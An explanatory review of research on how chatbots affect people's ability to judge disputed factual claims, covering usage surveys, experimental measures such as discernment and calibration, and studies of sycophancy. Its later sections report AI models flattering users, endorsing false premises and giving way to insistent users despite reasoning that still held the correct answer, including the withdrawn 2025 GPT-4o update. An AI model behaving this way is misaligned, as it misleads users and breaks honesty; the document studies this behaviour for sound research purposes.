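# How chatbots affect users' ability to judge contested factual claims

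## What judging a disputed claim involves, and where chatbots enter

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are statistical models of text. Among other things, people ask them whether claims they have heard are true, such as that a vaccine is dangerous or that a senator voted for a certain law. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have begun to measure how these conversations affect people's beliefs. Their work bears on two separate questions: whether a conversation moved a person's belief about a claim towards the truth, and whether it left the person better or worse at judging the next claim, when the chatbot may not be there to help. A chatbot could correct someone's belief about one claim yet leave them worse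 at judging others.

Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours one September evening going over his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He recounts in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that he told the chatbot he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he leans left on immigrants and refugees. ChatGPT described what Senator Shelley Moore Capito had supported on immigration and explained why it could offer less about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. Johnson complained that he had only wanted to touch on the subject. By the end, he still had to look into the county commission races, but he said, "I wouldn't feel too bad if I had to do the election today."

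### The steps of judging

Part of what Johnson wanted to know has a true answer, since a senator either supported a bill or did not. Forming a belief about such a question takes several steps, and a chatbot can help or mislead the user at each one.

The person has to word the question, and the wording affects the answer. Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, had 937 US adults question ChatGPT in November 2024 on topics that ranged from immigration to highway repair. One participant wanted "convincing information to tell others how awful artificial sweeteners are". Another asked ChatGPT why it defended illegal immigration. Both prompts take the answer for granted, and a chatbot can either point that out or go along with it. The participants were gathering material for an imagined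 talk with neighbours, which may have made one-sided requests more common than they would be in everyday use. Only 19.1% of users tried any of the eight prompting techniques the researchers looked for, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, so most people probably rely on whatever wording comes naturally. Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins fellow who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, advised voters through NPR to keep their preferences out of their prompts.

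Chatbots save the most labour in finding evidence. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies political persuasion by AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that before a school board election he uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked which candidates matched him most closely. This doesn't help much if the evidence is wrong. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a tester who asked Claude how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district and got registration deadlines later than the real ones, which could have caused anyone who trusted them to miss the chance to register. The tester was part of a study of seven chatbot products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or out of date. Anthropic objected that the testers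 had partly used a programmers' interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared both means of access and found similar results.

The reader then has to weigh the evidence, because some sources are more reliable than others. A page of search results at least shows who published each source, whereas a chatbot blends its material into one answer with a uniform tone. Little had been published on Fetty Anderson's immigration views, and ChatGPT helped Johnson by telling him that it had avoided filling the gap with generic Democratic positions. Another voter in the same NPR story, Tyler Black of Nashville, checks one chatbot's answers against another's. Batista thinks this is better than asking the same model twice but has seen no evidence that it works. Many people do not check at all, even when checking takes one click. *Chatty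 chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment at Penn State with an AI health assistant that gave false answers, including that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy as a cancer treatment. Nearly half of the participants who had the option to verify the answer did so.

The person must also decide how sure to be. This step gets less attention than the others because it happens silently, and because someone can hold a true belief while being too sure or not sure enough of it. Batista worries about chatbots' effect on this step in particular: "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." Researchers therefore measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, separately from discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

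The last step is revising a judgment when new evidence or an objection turns up. A conversation differs most from a web page at this step, because the user can object and get a reply. When Johnson complained about the length of the immigration answer, ChatGPT conceded the point and joked that it had given him a policy seminar. Conceding a complaint about length is harmless. But if a chatbot concedes just as easily when a user disputes a correct statement of fact, the user loses the correction, and the chatbot's agreement looks like independent support for the mistake.

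### Contested factual claims

A contested factual claim is one that people publicly dispute but that evidence can in principle settle. What counts as judging it well depends partly on whether experts have already settled it.

One disputed claim is that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Researchers have followed very large numbers of children and found no link, and specialists regard the question as closed, but the public still argues about it. The right standard for a belief about this claim is accuracy, so a person who moves from half-believing the claim to rejecting it has improved.

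The claim that years of using artificial sweeteners raise the risk of heart disease is unsettled. Some long-running studies find more heart disease among heavy users. But people who are already overweight or diabetic are more likely to switch to sweeteners, and specialists still disagree about how much of the pattern the sweeteners cause. Judging such a claim well means being suitably uncertain, so someone who comes away from a chatbot certain that it is true or false has judged badly, even if a later trial supports their answer.

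Whether the United States should admit more refugees depends partly on values, so it is not a contested factual claim. Facts such as how many refugees find work bear on it, but two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about what a country owes to strangers. Much of Johnson's choice between candidates also depended on values. Such questions have no established correct answer, so a chatbot that changes someone's mind about refugee policy makes that person neither more nor less accurate.

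Presenting both sides evenly therefore helps someone asking about sweeteners but misleads someone asking about vaccines and autism. Open questions become settled as studies accumulate, and people who reject an expert consensus often dispute who the experts are. The distinction between open and settled questions is still usable, because for any claim one can ask what the available evidence supports and how firmly.

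### How a chatbot produces an answer

Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, and then train it further, partly on human judgments of its replies, to give helpful answers. When a user asks a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software picks one, repeating this until the answer is complete. Many current models first generate intermediate reasoning that the user may not see. Without web search, the model can draw only on the user's message and on numerical weights that were fixed when its training ended. It has no file of checked facts to consult, and it produces true and false sentences by the same process and with equal fluency. Associated Press' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information* attributes both the range of chatbots' answers and their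 proneness to error to their ability to predict a plausible next word. With web search, the software sends queries to a search engine and gives the model text from the resulting pages along with the question. The model then uses both to write its answer, usually with links.

Web search makes chatbots' answers more current and easier to check, but their quality now depends on which pages the software retrieves. States United, a US democracy organisation, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from late 2025 and early 2026 to election questions about six states. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its responses, and Google's AI did so in 55.6%. Wikipedia supplied more than 12% of all links in 2026.

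A chatbot's answer can mislead a user through sycophancy, persuasion or confident error. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to side with the user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy or balance, which training on human approval can encourage. Johnson had noticed this tendency, and called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser". Persuasion means changing a person's mind by argument, and it can serve both true and false claims. Rand attributes chatbots' persuasiveness to their clear explanations and their supply of facts, or statements that sound like facts. A confident error is a false answer given with no sign of doubt, so a user who is given the wrong registration deadline can't tell from the way it is stated that it is wrong.

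### How many people ask, and what they ask for

About half of US adults (49%) now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 adults. Some 42% of adults use them to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 13% for news. More adults (60%) read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so many people see AI answers without opening a chatbot.

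Health is the most common of the relevant subjects that people bring to chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that in a June Pew survey, 34% of adults chose at least one of eight listed health reasons for using a chatbot. A quarter of adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among adults who use chatbots for health, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful. But in an earlier Pew survey, covered by Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated chatbots extremely or very accurate on health.

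Fewer people use chatbots for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use at 10% across its international sample, up from 7% a year earlier, with 1% naming AI as their main source. Press Gazette (2026) reports that the figure is not rising in Britain or the United States. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask how reliable a source is, which leaves the weighing step to the chatbot as well. In the 27 countries where the institute asked about clicking through to the original source, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often click through, which is fewer than half of those users.

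Estimates of how many people use chatbots for politics depend heavily on the question. In October, 8% of US adults told Pew they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections (Pew Research Center, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). Of that 8%, 71% were checking the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere, or just under 6% of all adults. A broader question produced a much larger number in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults. About 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally.

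Only 9% of Americans are extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable, and only 20% find it easy to verify, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Some of this wariness comes from people who don't use chatbots, 76% of whom give distrust of chatbots' accuracy as at least a minor reason for not using them, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results* (2026). In the Reuters Institute data, 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

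Surveys rely on what people remember doing. The largest body of evidence on what people actually type to chatbots about politics comes from *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), which analysed 4.30 million conversations from three public collections covering 2023 to 2025. Two language models classified the users' messages, and Zu checked the labels against 3,000 messages coded by hand. A conversation counted as political if at least one message concerned public power or governing, a broad definition that includes tax forms and benefit rules as well as elections. By that definition, 3.9% of conversations were political.

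Most of the nearly 249,000 political messages were practical. Users sought information or an explanation in 64.7% of them, asked for help with writing in 13.0%, and had the chatbot summarise, translate or otherwise process a document in 11.8%. Opinion and argument made up 9.4%. Elections and voting were the topic of only 4.8% of political conversations in the largest collection, well behind legislation and government services. Argument was more common in conversations that users had chosen to share publicly, where it made up 25.0% of political messages. The share of US political conversations in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points when the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential race, with no clear change among users elsewhere.

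These collections are not a sample of all chatbot users. One came from a site for comparing models, and another contains only conversations that people made public. The human coders and the model also agreed only moderately on a message's purpose, at about 64%, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between asking and arguing is too wide for coding errors to account for it. An experiment in which a participant debates a chatbot about politics therefore reproduces a fairly rare kind of exchange. Users more typically ask a question and read the reply, though they can still reveal a leaning, as the participant who asked about sweeteners did. How many of the information seekers were checking a disputed claim is unknown, because Zu's categories include fact-checking in information seeking.

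## How user studies measure the effect

Researchers measure how chatbots' answers affect people's beliefs by running experiments that randomly assign participants to different chatbots. Surveys and chat logs show what people ask, but they can't isolate the effect of the answers, because people who ask about a disputed claim already differ from people who don't.

### The standard experiment

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, used what has become the usual sequence to study belief in conspiracy theories. Their participants, US adults from an online research platform, described a theory they found credible and explained what had convinced them. A language model condensed each account into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to groups.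 In one of the two experiments, some people talked with a chatbot that argued against their theory, while others talked with it about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Everyone then rated the same statement again. In an earlier experiment of this kind, the researchers also contacted participants about 12 days later.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so the effect of the conversation is the average change in the group that had it minus the average change in the control group. Subtracting the control group's change matters because ratings can change without any persuasion. Costello and colleagues kept only people whose first rating was at least 50, and some of those people had rated the statement a little higher than they normally would. Their second ratings tend to be lower even if nobody argues with them, which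 statisticians call regression to the mean. If ratings fall from 80 to 65 after a conversation about the theory, and from 80 to 77 after a chat about pets, the conversation about the theory accounts for 12 of the 15 points.

Other studies vary the sequence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which every participant had at least three exchanges with a chatbot that tried to change their mind. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see a warning beforehand. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes a two-wave study that used block randomisation. The researchers grouped participants by party and trust in AI, then randomised within each group to balance both traits across conditions.

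The change in rating measures how far a conversation moved belief in one claim. A drop in belief is an improvement only if the claim is false, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some conspiracies are real. A change in one belief is also little evidence of a change in someone's ability to judge claims. A chatbot that argued against everything its users believed would talk them out of true beliefs as well as false ones, but a study that recruited only people with false beliefs would measure only the corrections.

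In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19 before and after questioning an AI adviser, which argued for the correct answer only half the time. Participants switched their answer in more than a third of these sessions, but because they switched in both directions, their accuracy fell only from 61.4% to 60.0%.

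### Discernment and response bias

Measuring ability takes a mixture of true and false claims. The simplest score is a subtraction:

discernment = mean belief in true claims − mean belief in false claims

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 US participants 40 political headlines, half of them true. They measured each person's discernment as the share of true headlines believed minus the share of false headlines believed. A person who believed every headline, or none, would score zero.

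These two people have the same discernment but opposite response biases, since one calls everything true and the other calls everything false. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, gives each quality its own number. Let H be the share of true claims that a person calls true, and F the share of false claims that the person calls true. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

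c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52, and 20% becomes −0.84. A d′ of zero means the person can't tell true claims from false ones, and higher values mean better discernment. Response bias is measured by c, which is positive when the person leans towards calling claims false and negative when they lean towards calling them true.

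A person might judge 70% of true claims and 40% of false claims to be true before some chatbot conversations, and 50% and 20% afterward.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims called true (H) | 70% | 50% |
| False claims called true (F) | 40% | 20% |
| Difference (H − F) | 30 points | 30 points |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| c | −0.14 | 0.42 |

If a person came to believe 20% of false claims instead of 40%, and 50% of true claims instead of 70%, a study that tested only false claims would report that belief in falsehoods had halved. But the person would have become more sceptical and hardly more discerning, because belief in both kinds of claim fell by 20 points. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, they would get 65% right both before and after the change. If nine in ten of the claims were true, their accuracy would drop from 69% to 53%. That mix may be closer to ordinary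 life. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) points out that people meet more true news than false, and argues that a general rise in scepticism could therefore do harm.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong that tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. These interventions reduced false beliefs, but they could also make people more suspicious of true information. People lean slightly towards scepticism even without these interventions. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants, found that they rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap, and were somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true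 news.

Simple subtraction can also mislead, because the size of the gap depends partly on response bias. Suppose the person in the example, who had a d′ of 0.78 before the conversations, became so suspicious that they called only 13% of true claims true. If their d′ stayed the same, they would call about 3% of false claims true. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 10, although their ability to tell the claims apart had not changed.

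Seabrooke and colleagues therefore prefer a method that uses the whole rating scale. They treat each point on the scale as the cut-off for "true", calculate H and F for each cut-off, and plot the pairs as a curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who separates true claims from false ones perfectly. Two of them had earlier applied the method to data on Bad News, an online game that teaches players to spot manipulation by having them spread misinformation. In all but two of the datasets, players became more sceptical without becoming better at telling true headlines from false.

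To calculate d′ from a rating scale, researchers have to pick one cut-off. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* counted ratings of six to ten as "true", which produced median d′ values between 0.25 and 0.40. The calculation also fails when a person calls all or none of the claims true, because z then has no finite value. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced a share of 0 with 1/(2N) and a share of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of claims. With 20 headlines per category, the limits were 2.5% and 97.5%.

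Hubeny and colleagues also calculated c separately for headlines that did and did not suit a participant's politics. The difference measures myside bias, the tendency to accept welcome claims more readily whether or not they are true. A sycophantic chatbot could make users more credulous about welcome claims and more dismissive of unwelcome ones without changing their average c. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* recommends reporting discernment alongside separate scores for recognising true news, recognising false news, excessive distrust and excessive credulity, because two interventions can raise discernment equally in different ways.

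### Confidence and calibration

Calling a claim true at 55% confidence is different from calling it true at 95%. The Brier score takes this into account. For each claim, let p be the probability that the person gives to its being true, and let o be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Over N claims:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Giving a true claim a 90% probability adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, while giving a false claim 90% adds 0.81, so confident mistakes raise the score a lot. Someone who gives every claim 50% scores 0.25 regardless of which claims are true.

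Rahman and colleagues asked participants for a true-or-false answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Here, p is the person's confidence in the answer and o records whether the answer was right. Participants had a Brier score of 0.335 after talking to the single adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by stating 50% confidence every time. They scored 0.231 after a debate in which two AI advisers argued opposite sides.

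The Brier score combines calibration and discernment. On a test where half the claims are true, a person who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. To measure calibration alone, researchers group answers by stated confidence and check how many in each group were right. If people are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they gave with 80% confidence should be correct. Rahman and colleagues' participants were overconfident after both kinds of conversation, and most overconfident when they were more than 80% confident.

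A rise in confidence is hard to interpret without also measuring accuracy. People who move from a hesitant true belief to a firm one have usually improved. But in the COVID-19 experiment, participants with mainstream views sometimes started with a wrong answer and kept it. When they did, their confidence rose about twice as much after the single adviser as after the debate.

### Accuracy on new claims

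None of these scores by itself shows how well people judge claims without help. DeVerna and colleagues placed the fact-check directly under each headline, and Rahman and colleagues' participants gave their final answer just after hearing arguments about the same claim, so both experiments measured assisted accuracy. To measure unassisted accuracy, researchers have to take the chatbot away, test people on claims they have not discussed with it, and compare them with people who never had its help.

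Repeating the same questions after a chatbot conversation does not show on its own whether people have become better at judging new claims. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) measured people's political knowledge before and after they talked to a chatbot set up as a tutor. The chatbot had the questions from the first survey and helped people reason through them without giving the final answers. The second survey asked the same questions, so any gain showed that people had learnt about those questions.

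New claims can also distort the result, because they may be easier or harder to judge than the old ones. In an earlier study of the game Bad News in India, players were better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing, but everyone had seen one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards. Seabrooke and colleagues ran the same procedure with 150 Indian participants, swapped the sets for about half of them, and found no overall improvement. Claims that nearly everyone already judges correctly are also a poor test. In the original evaluation of the game, the true headlines had been so widely reported that trust in them was close to the top of the scale before anyone played, which left almost no room for improvement.

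### Design choices that change what a result means

Experiments that measure the same outcome can answer different questions, depending largely on what the researchers told the chatbot to do. They usually do this in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) compares a default chatbot with others instructed to give feedback confirming or challenging a user's guess. The default chatbot shows how that version of the product ordinarily behaves, while the instructed ones show what consistent agreement or challenge can do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), two system prompts were identical except that one told the chatbot to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". This isolates the effect of adding that instruction to a chatbot that may already be somewhat agreeable.

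The comparison group matters as much, because it determines which effect a study measures. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also had a group that went straight to its final decision without any chat. Comparing chatbot users with such a group measures the whole effect of having a conversation, including the extra time to think. Comparing them with people who had an unrelated chat, like the one about cats and dogs, separates the effect of discussing the claim from the general effect of talking to a chatbot. Comparing them with people who read a fixed text measures what the back-and-forth adds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports studies that compared multi-turn conversations with single messages written by a language model. For someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, the most useful comparison is often with web search, since many people would otherwise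 look the claim up and a chatbot could be better than doing nothing but worse than a search engine.

Studies of sycophancy need a neutral chatbot for comparison. If people who talk to an agreeable chatbot become more extreme than people who talk to a hostile one, the agreeable chatbot may have pushed the first group or the hostile one may have restrained the second. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) therefore compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives, and two of the experiments also included a chatbot that challenged participants. To check that each chatbot had behaved as intended, the researchers analysed its replies and asked participants about it.

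Studies also differ in who chooses the topic. Costello and colleagues let participants name their own conspiracy theory, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes a study in which people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight exchanges. People care about such topics and know their own reasons, but everyone discusses something different. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes studies that assigned each participant a political issue at random, which made the results easier to compare but gave some people an issue they had hardly thought about. These studies also measured participants' attitudes towards the issue, and a shift in attitude does not show whether their judgments became more accurate.

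Scoring accuracy requires an answer key. Rahman and colleagues took their claims from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers, and removed claims whose truth was likely to change over time. This works for settled questions, but neither "true" nor "false" can serve as the key for an open one, such as the claim about artificial sweeteners. Researchers could instead compare people's confidence with the spread of expert opinion, but that key would depend on which experts they asked.

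Of the 3,988 people who entered Costello and colleagues' first experiment, 1,290 remained in the analysis. The largest group of exclusions, 1,828 people, had not described a conspiracy theory. Leaving them out narrows the group to which the result applies, but it doesn't distort the comparison between conditions because the exclusion was based on what people wrote before the conversation. Dropout after assignment is a bigger threat to the comparison. If people who dislike being contradicted leave the debunking group early, those who stay will look more persuadable than the whole group was. Only 38 people dropped out after assignment, about 3% of those still eligible, so dropout can't have moved the overall result much.

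Most participants come from websites that pay people to complete studies. Hubeny and colleagues paid $6 for about half an hour and admitted only people with a 95% approval rate on earlier tasks. Even so, 72 of the 301 people who completed their second study failed an attention check. Payment can also depend on the conversation. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people earned a bonus if their chats ranked in the top half for being engaged and on topic. Xue and colleagues required at least five turns with ChatGPT before paying anyone. These rules may produce longer and more attentive conversations than people have on their own, since most everyday political messages to chatbots ask for information or practical help.

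The conversations are also short. The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on the study in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* and 18 minutes on Xue and colleagues' experiment. Contacting participants again later can show whether the effect of one conversation lasted, but not what months of regular use would do, because over that time people might come to trust the chatbot more, learn its weaknesses or stop checking claims themselves.

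### Why random assignment does not isolate what the chatbot wrote

Even when a study randomly assigns people to chatbots, the conversation each person has depends partly on that person, whereas everyone given a leaflet or an advertisement sees the same words. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) illustrates the problem with a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll, both randomly assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down, while the troll answers with an insult and the conversation gets nastier. As a result, only the troll has a very rude conversation, although both people are in the "rude" condition.

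The experiment still measures a well-defined effect. If Y(z) is the outcome a person would have after assignment to chatbot z, then the effect of assigning people to z rather than z′ is the average of Y(z) − Y(z′) over everyone. This is the right quantity for a company or regulator comparing two products. But researchers often want to know the effect of one feature of the replies, such as the number of facts, and the experiment doesn't randomize how many facts each person receives. For example, a curious user who asks for sources might get ten facts, while a bored user who types "whatever" gets two. If the curious user changes their mind more, the facts may have persuaded them, or they may have been more open to persuasion from the start.

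Furniturewala and colleagues analyzed 397 conversations and concluded that fuller explanations increased knowledge entirely through the user's mental engagement, which they estimated from words in the user's messages. But reflective people may write such messages, draw fuller explanations from the chatbot and learn more in any case. The researchers adjusted for age, ideology and several other traits, but this accounts only for the differences they measured. DeVerna and colleagues had a simpler form of this problem when they let some participants choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks. Those who looked were 29 percentage points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. The researchers warn against attributing this difference to the fact-checks, because participants chose for themselves whether to look.

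A reply with more facts is usually longer and may sound more expert, so even assigning replies at random doesn't show which of those qualities affected people's beliefs. Costello and colleagues partly addressed this problem by changing one instruction at a time, for instance telling the chatbot to argue without evidence or to keep its replies short. Because those comparisons are randomised, they are stronger evidence than the same team's analysis of which transcripts were associated with larger changes in belief. But they directly measure only the effect of an instruction, which can change several features of a reply at once.

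Fresh and Shin suggest randomising within the conversation. At a chosen turn, the software would pick the next reply at random from several options, whatever the user had just written. Researchers could then estimate the average of Y(h, a) − Y(h, a′), where h is the conversation so far and a and a′ are two possible replies. The estimate applies only to the points where the software intervened, and hardly any two conversations share the same history, so researchers would have to group similar ones. The meaning of a reply can also depend on what came before it. "I understand your concern" may sound sincere after a friendly exchange and patronising after a string of dismissive replies. Researchers can reduce this variation by limiting both sides to a fixed set of messages, but participants could then no longer put their objections in their own words.

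## Why agreement misleads even a careful reasoner

A user can weigh everything a chatbot says correctly and still become more confident in a false belief if its answers depend on what the user already thinks. Two mathematical models from February 2026 show how this happens, and one of the research teams also tested its model on people. How much this matters in practice depends on how readily chatbots agree with false claims, which depends partly on how developers train them.

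### Where the agreement comes from

Developers who train a chatbot on human judgments usually have people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. They use these choices to train a second program, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will like, and then adjust the chatbot so that the preference model scores its replies highly. If raters tend to pick replies that agree with the user, the chatbot learns to agree.

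Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset Anthropic had used in training. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature influenced the raters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the raters' choices. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and the raters also favoured truthful replies.

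The same team tested Claude 2's preference model on 266 misconceptions. The model scored an eloquent reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each agreeable reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, so typical agreeable replies would probably score lower. Human raters also became less reliable at choosing the correction as the misconceptions got harder. The raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves and had no internet access, so their mistakes probably came less from enjoying agreement than from being unable to tell which reply was right.

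The best-known public case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. It had reached users by Friday 25 April, and OpenAI began rolling it back the following Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

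Among other changes, OpenAI had started to reward the model for thumbs-up ratings from users. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. No published experiment separates the effect of the thumbs-up ratings from that of the other changes. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It therefore relied on users' approval to decide whether to release a model that it had just trained to seek more of that approval.

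Newer data suggest that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than this history implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in ratings from annotators in five countries. Much of it came from cases where the user was right and agreeing was correct. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the five-country annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

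Even a weak average preference for agreement can affect a chatbot, because training moves it towards the replies that score highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when agreeable replies are overrepresented among those replies. In the data behind *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), when exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Training on this data still made a model more sycophantic, so developers can't solve the problem just by deleting the worst examples.

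Developers also have language models rate replies against written criteria instead of relying on human taste. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write criteria for values such as supportiveness. Its criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model they trained on 20 sets of such criteria agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The difference is small, especially since the researchers picked values that seemed likely to produce it.

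In a rival explanation, approval matters much less. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, and added a statement endorsing a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the statement came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, than when it came from the user. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference. The researchers conclude that models treat whatever is in the conversation as information and give a user's bare assertion too much weight.

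Making a chatbot less sycophantic may also make it worse at accepting good evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. When the same suggestions came from a source described as reliable, Sonnet 5 adopted 98% and Opus 5 only 27%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so these figures are not error rates, and Opus 5 missed some right answers because it rejected correct suggestions.

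### How often current models give way

A user who insists gets far more agreement than one who asks once. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked several models 100 questions that rested on a false assumption. A second language model played a user who never conceded and made a new, usually fallacious argument every turn. One of these simulated users insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal, maintained this for several turns, and gave in on the twelfth. The researchers counted a model as giving in only if it asserted the false assumption outright or if its first answer did not correct it.

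| Model | No correction in first answer | Gave way within 5 turns | Gave way within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

The later columns also count the failures in the first. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own score. A human checked 50 of the verdicts on these questions and agreed with 86% of them. A five-turn conversation is ordinary, though few people would argue with a chatbot about traffic lights for 25 turns.

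In this experiment, the researchers could read some models' intermediate reasoning. When these models gave in, their reasoning still contained the correct answer in 50% to 89% of the turns analysed, depending on the model. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that the models gave in to please the user rather than because their assessment had changed, which fits poorly with Shapira and colleagues' account. The two teams tested different situations, though, one applying many turns of pressure and the other mostly a single assertion, so both causes may be at work.

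Chatbots can also agree inappropriately when a user asks only once. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models, including some older ones such as GPT-4o, single messages designed to invite agreement. The messages covered moral claims and users' opinions of themselves as well as facts. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. Putting a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. Chatbots that remember their users may therefore agree with them more.

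Web search does not reliably stop chatbots from accepting a user's false premise. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that GPT-5 accepted the false premise in 64% of news questions that contained one, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 20%. It also found that models took the user's version of events as given and then looked for material that fitted it.

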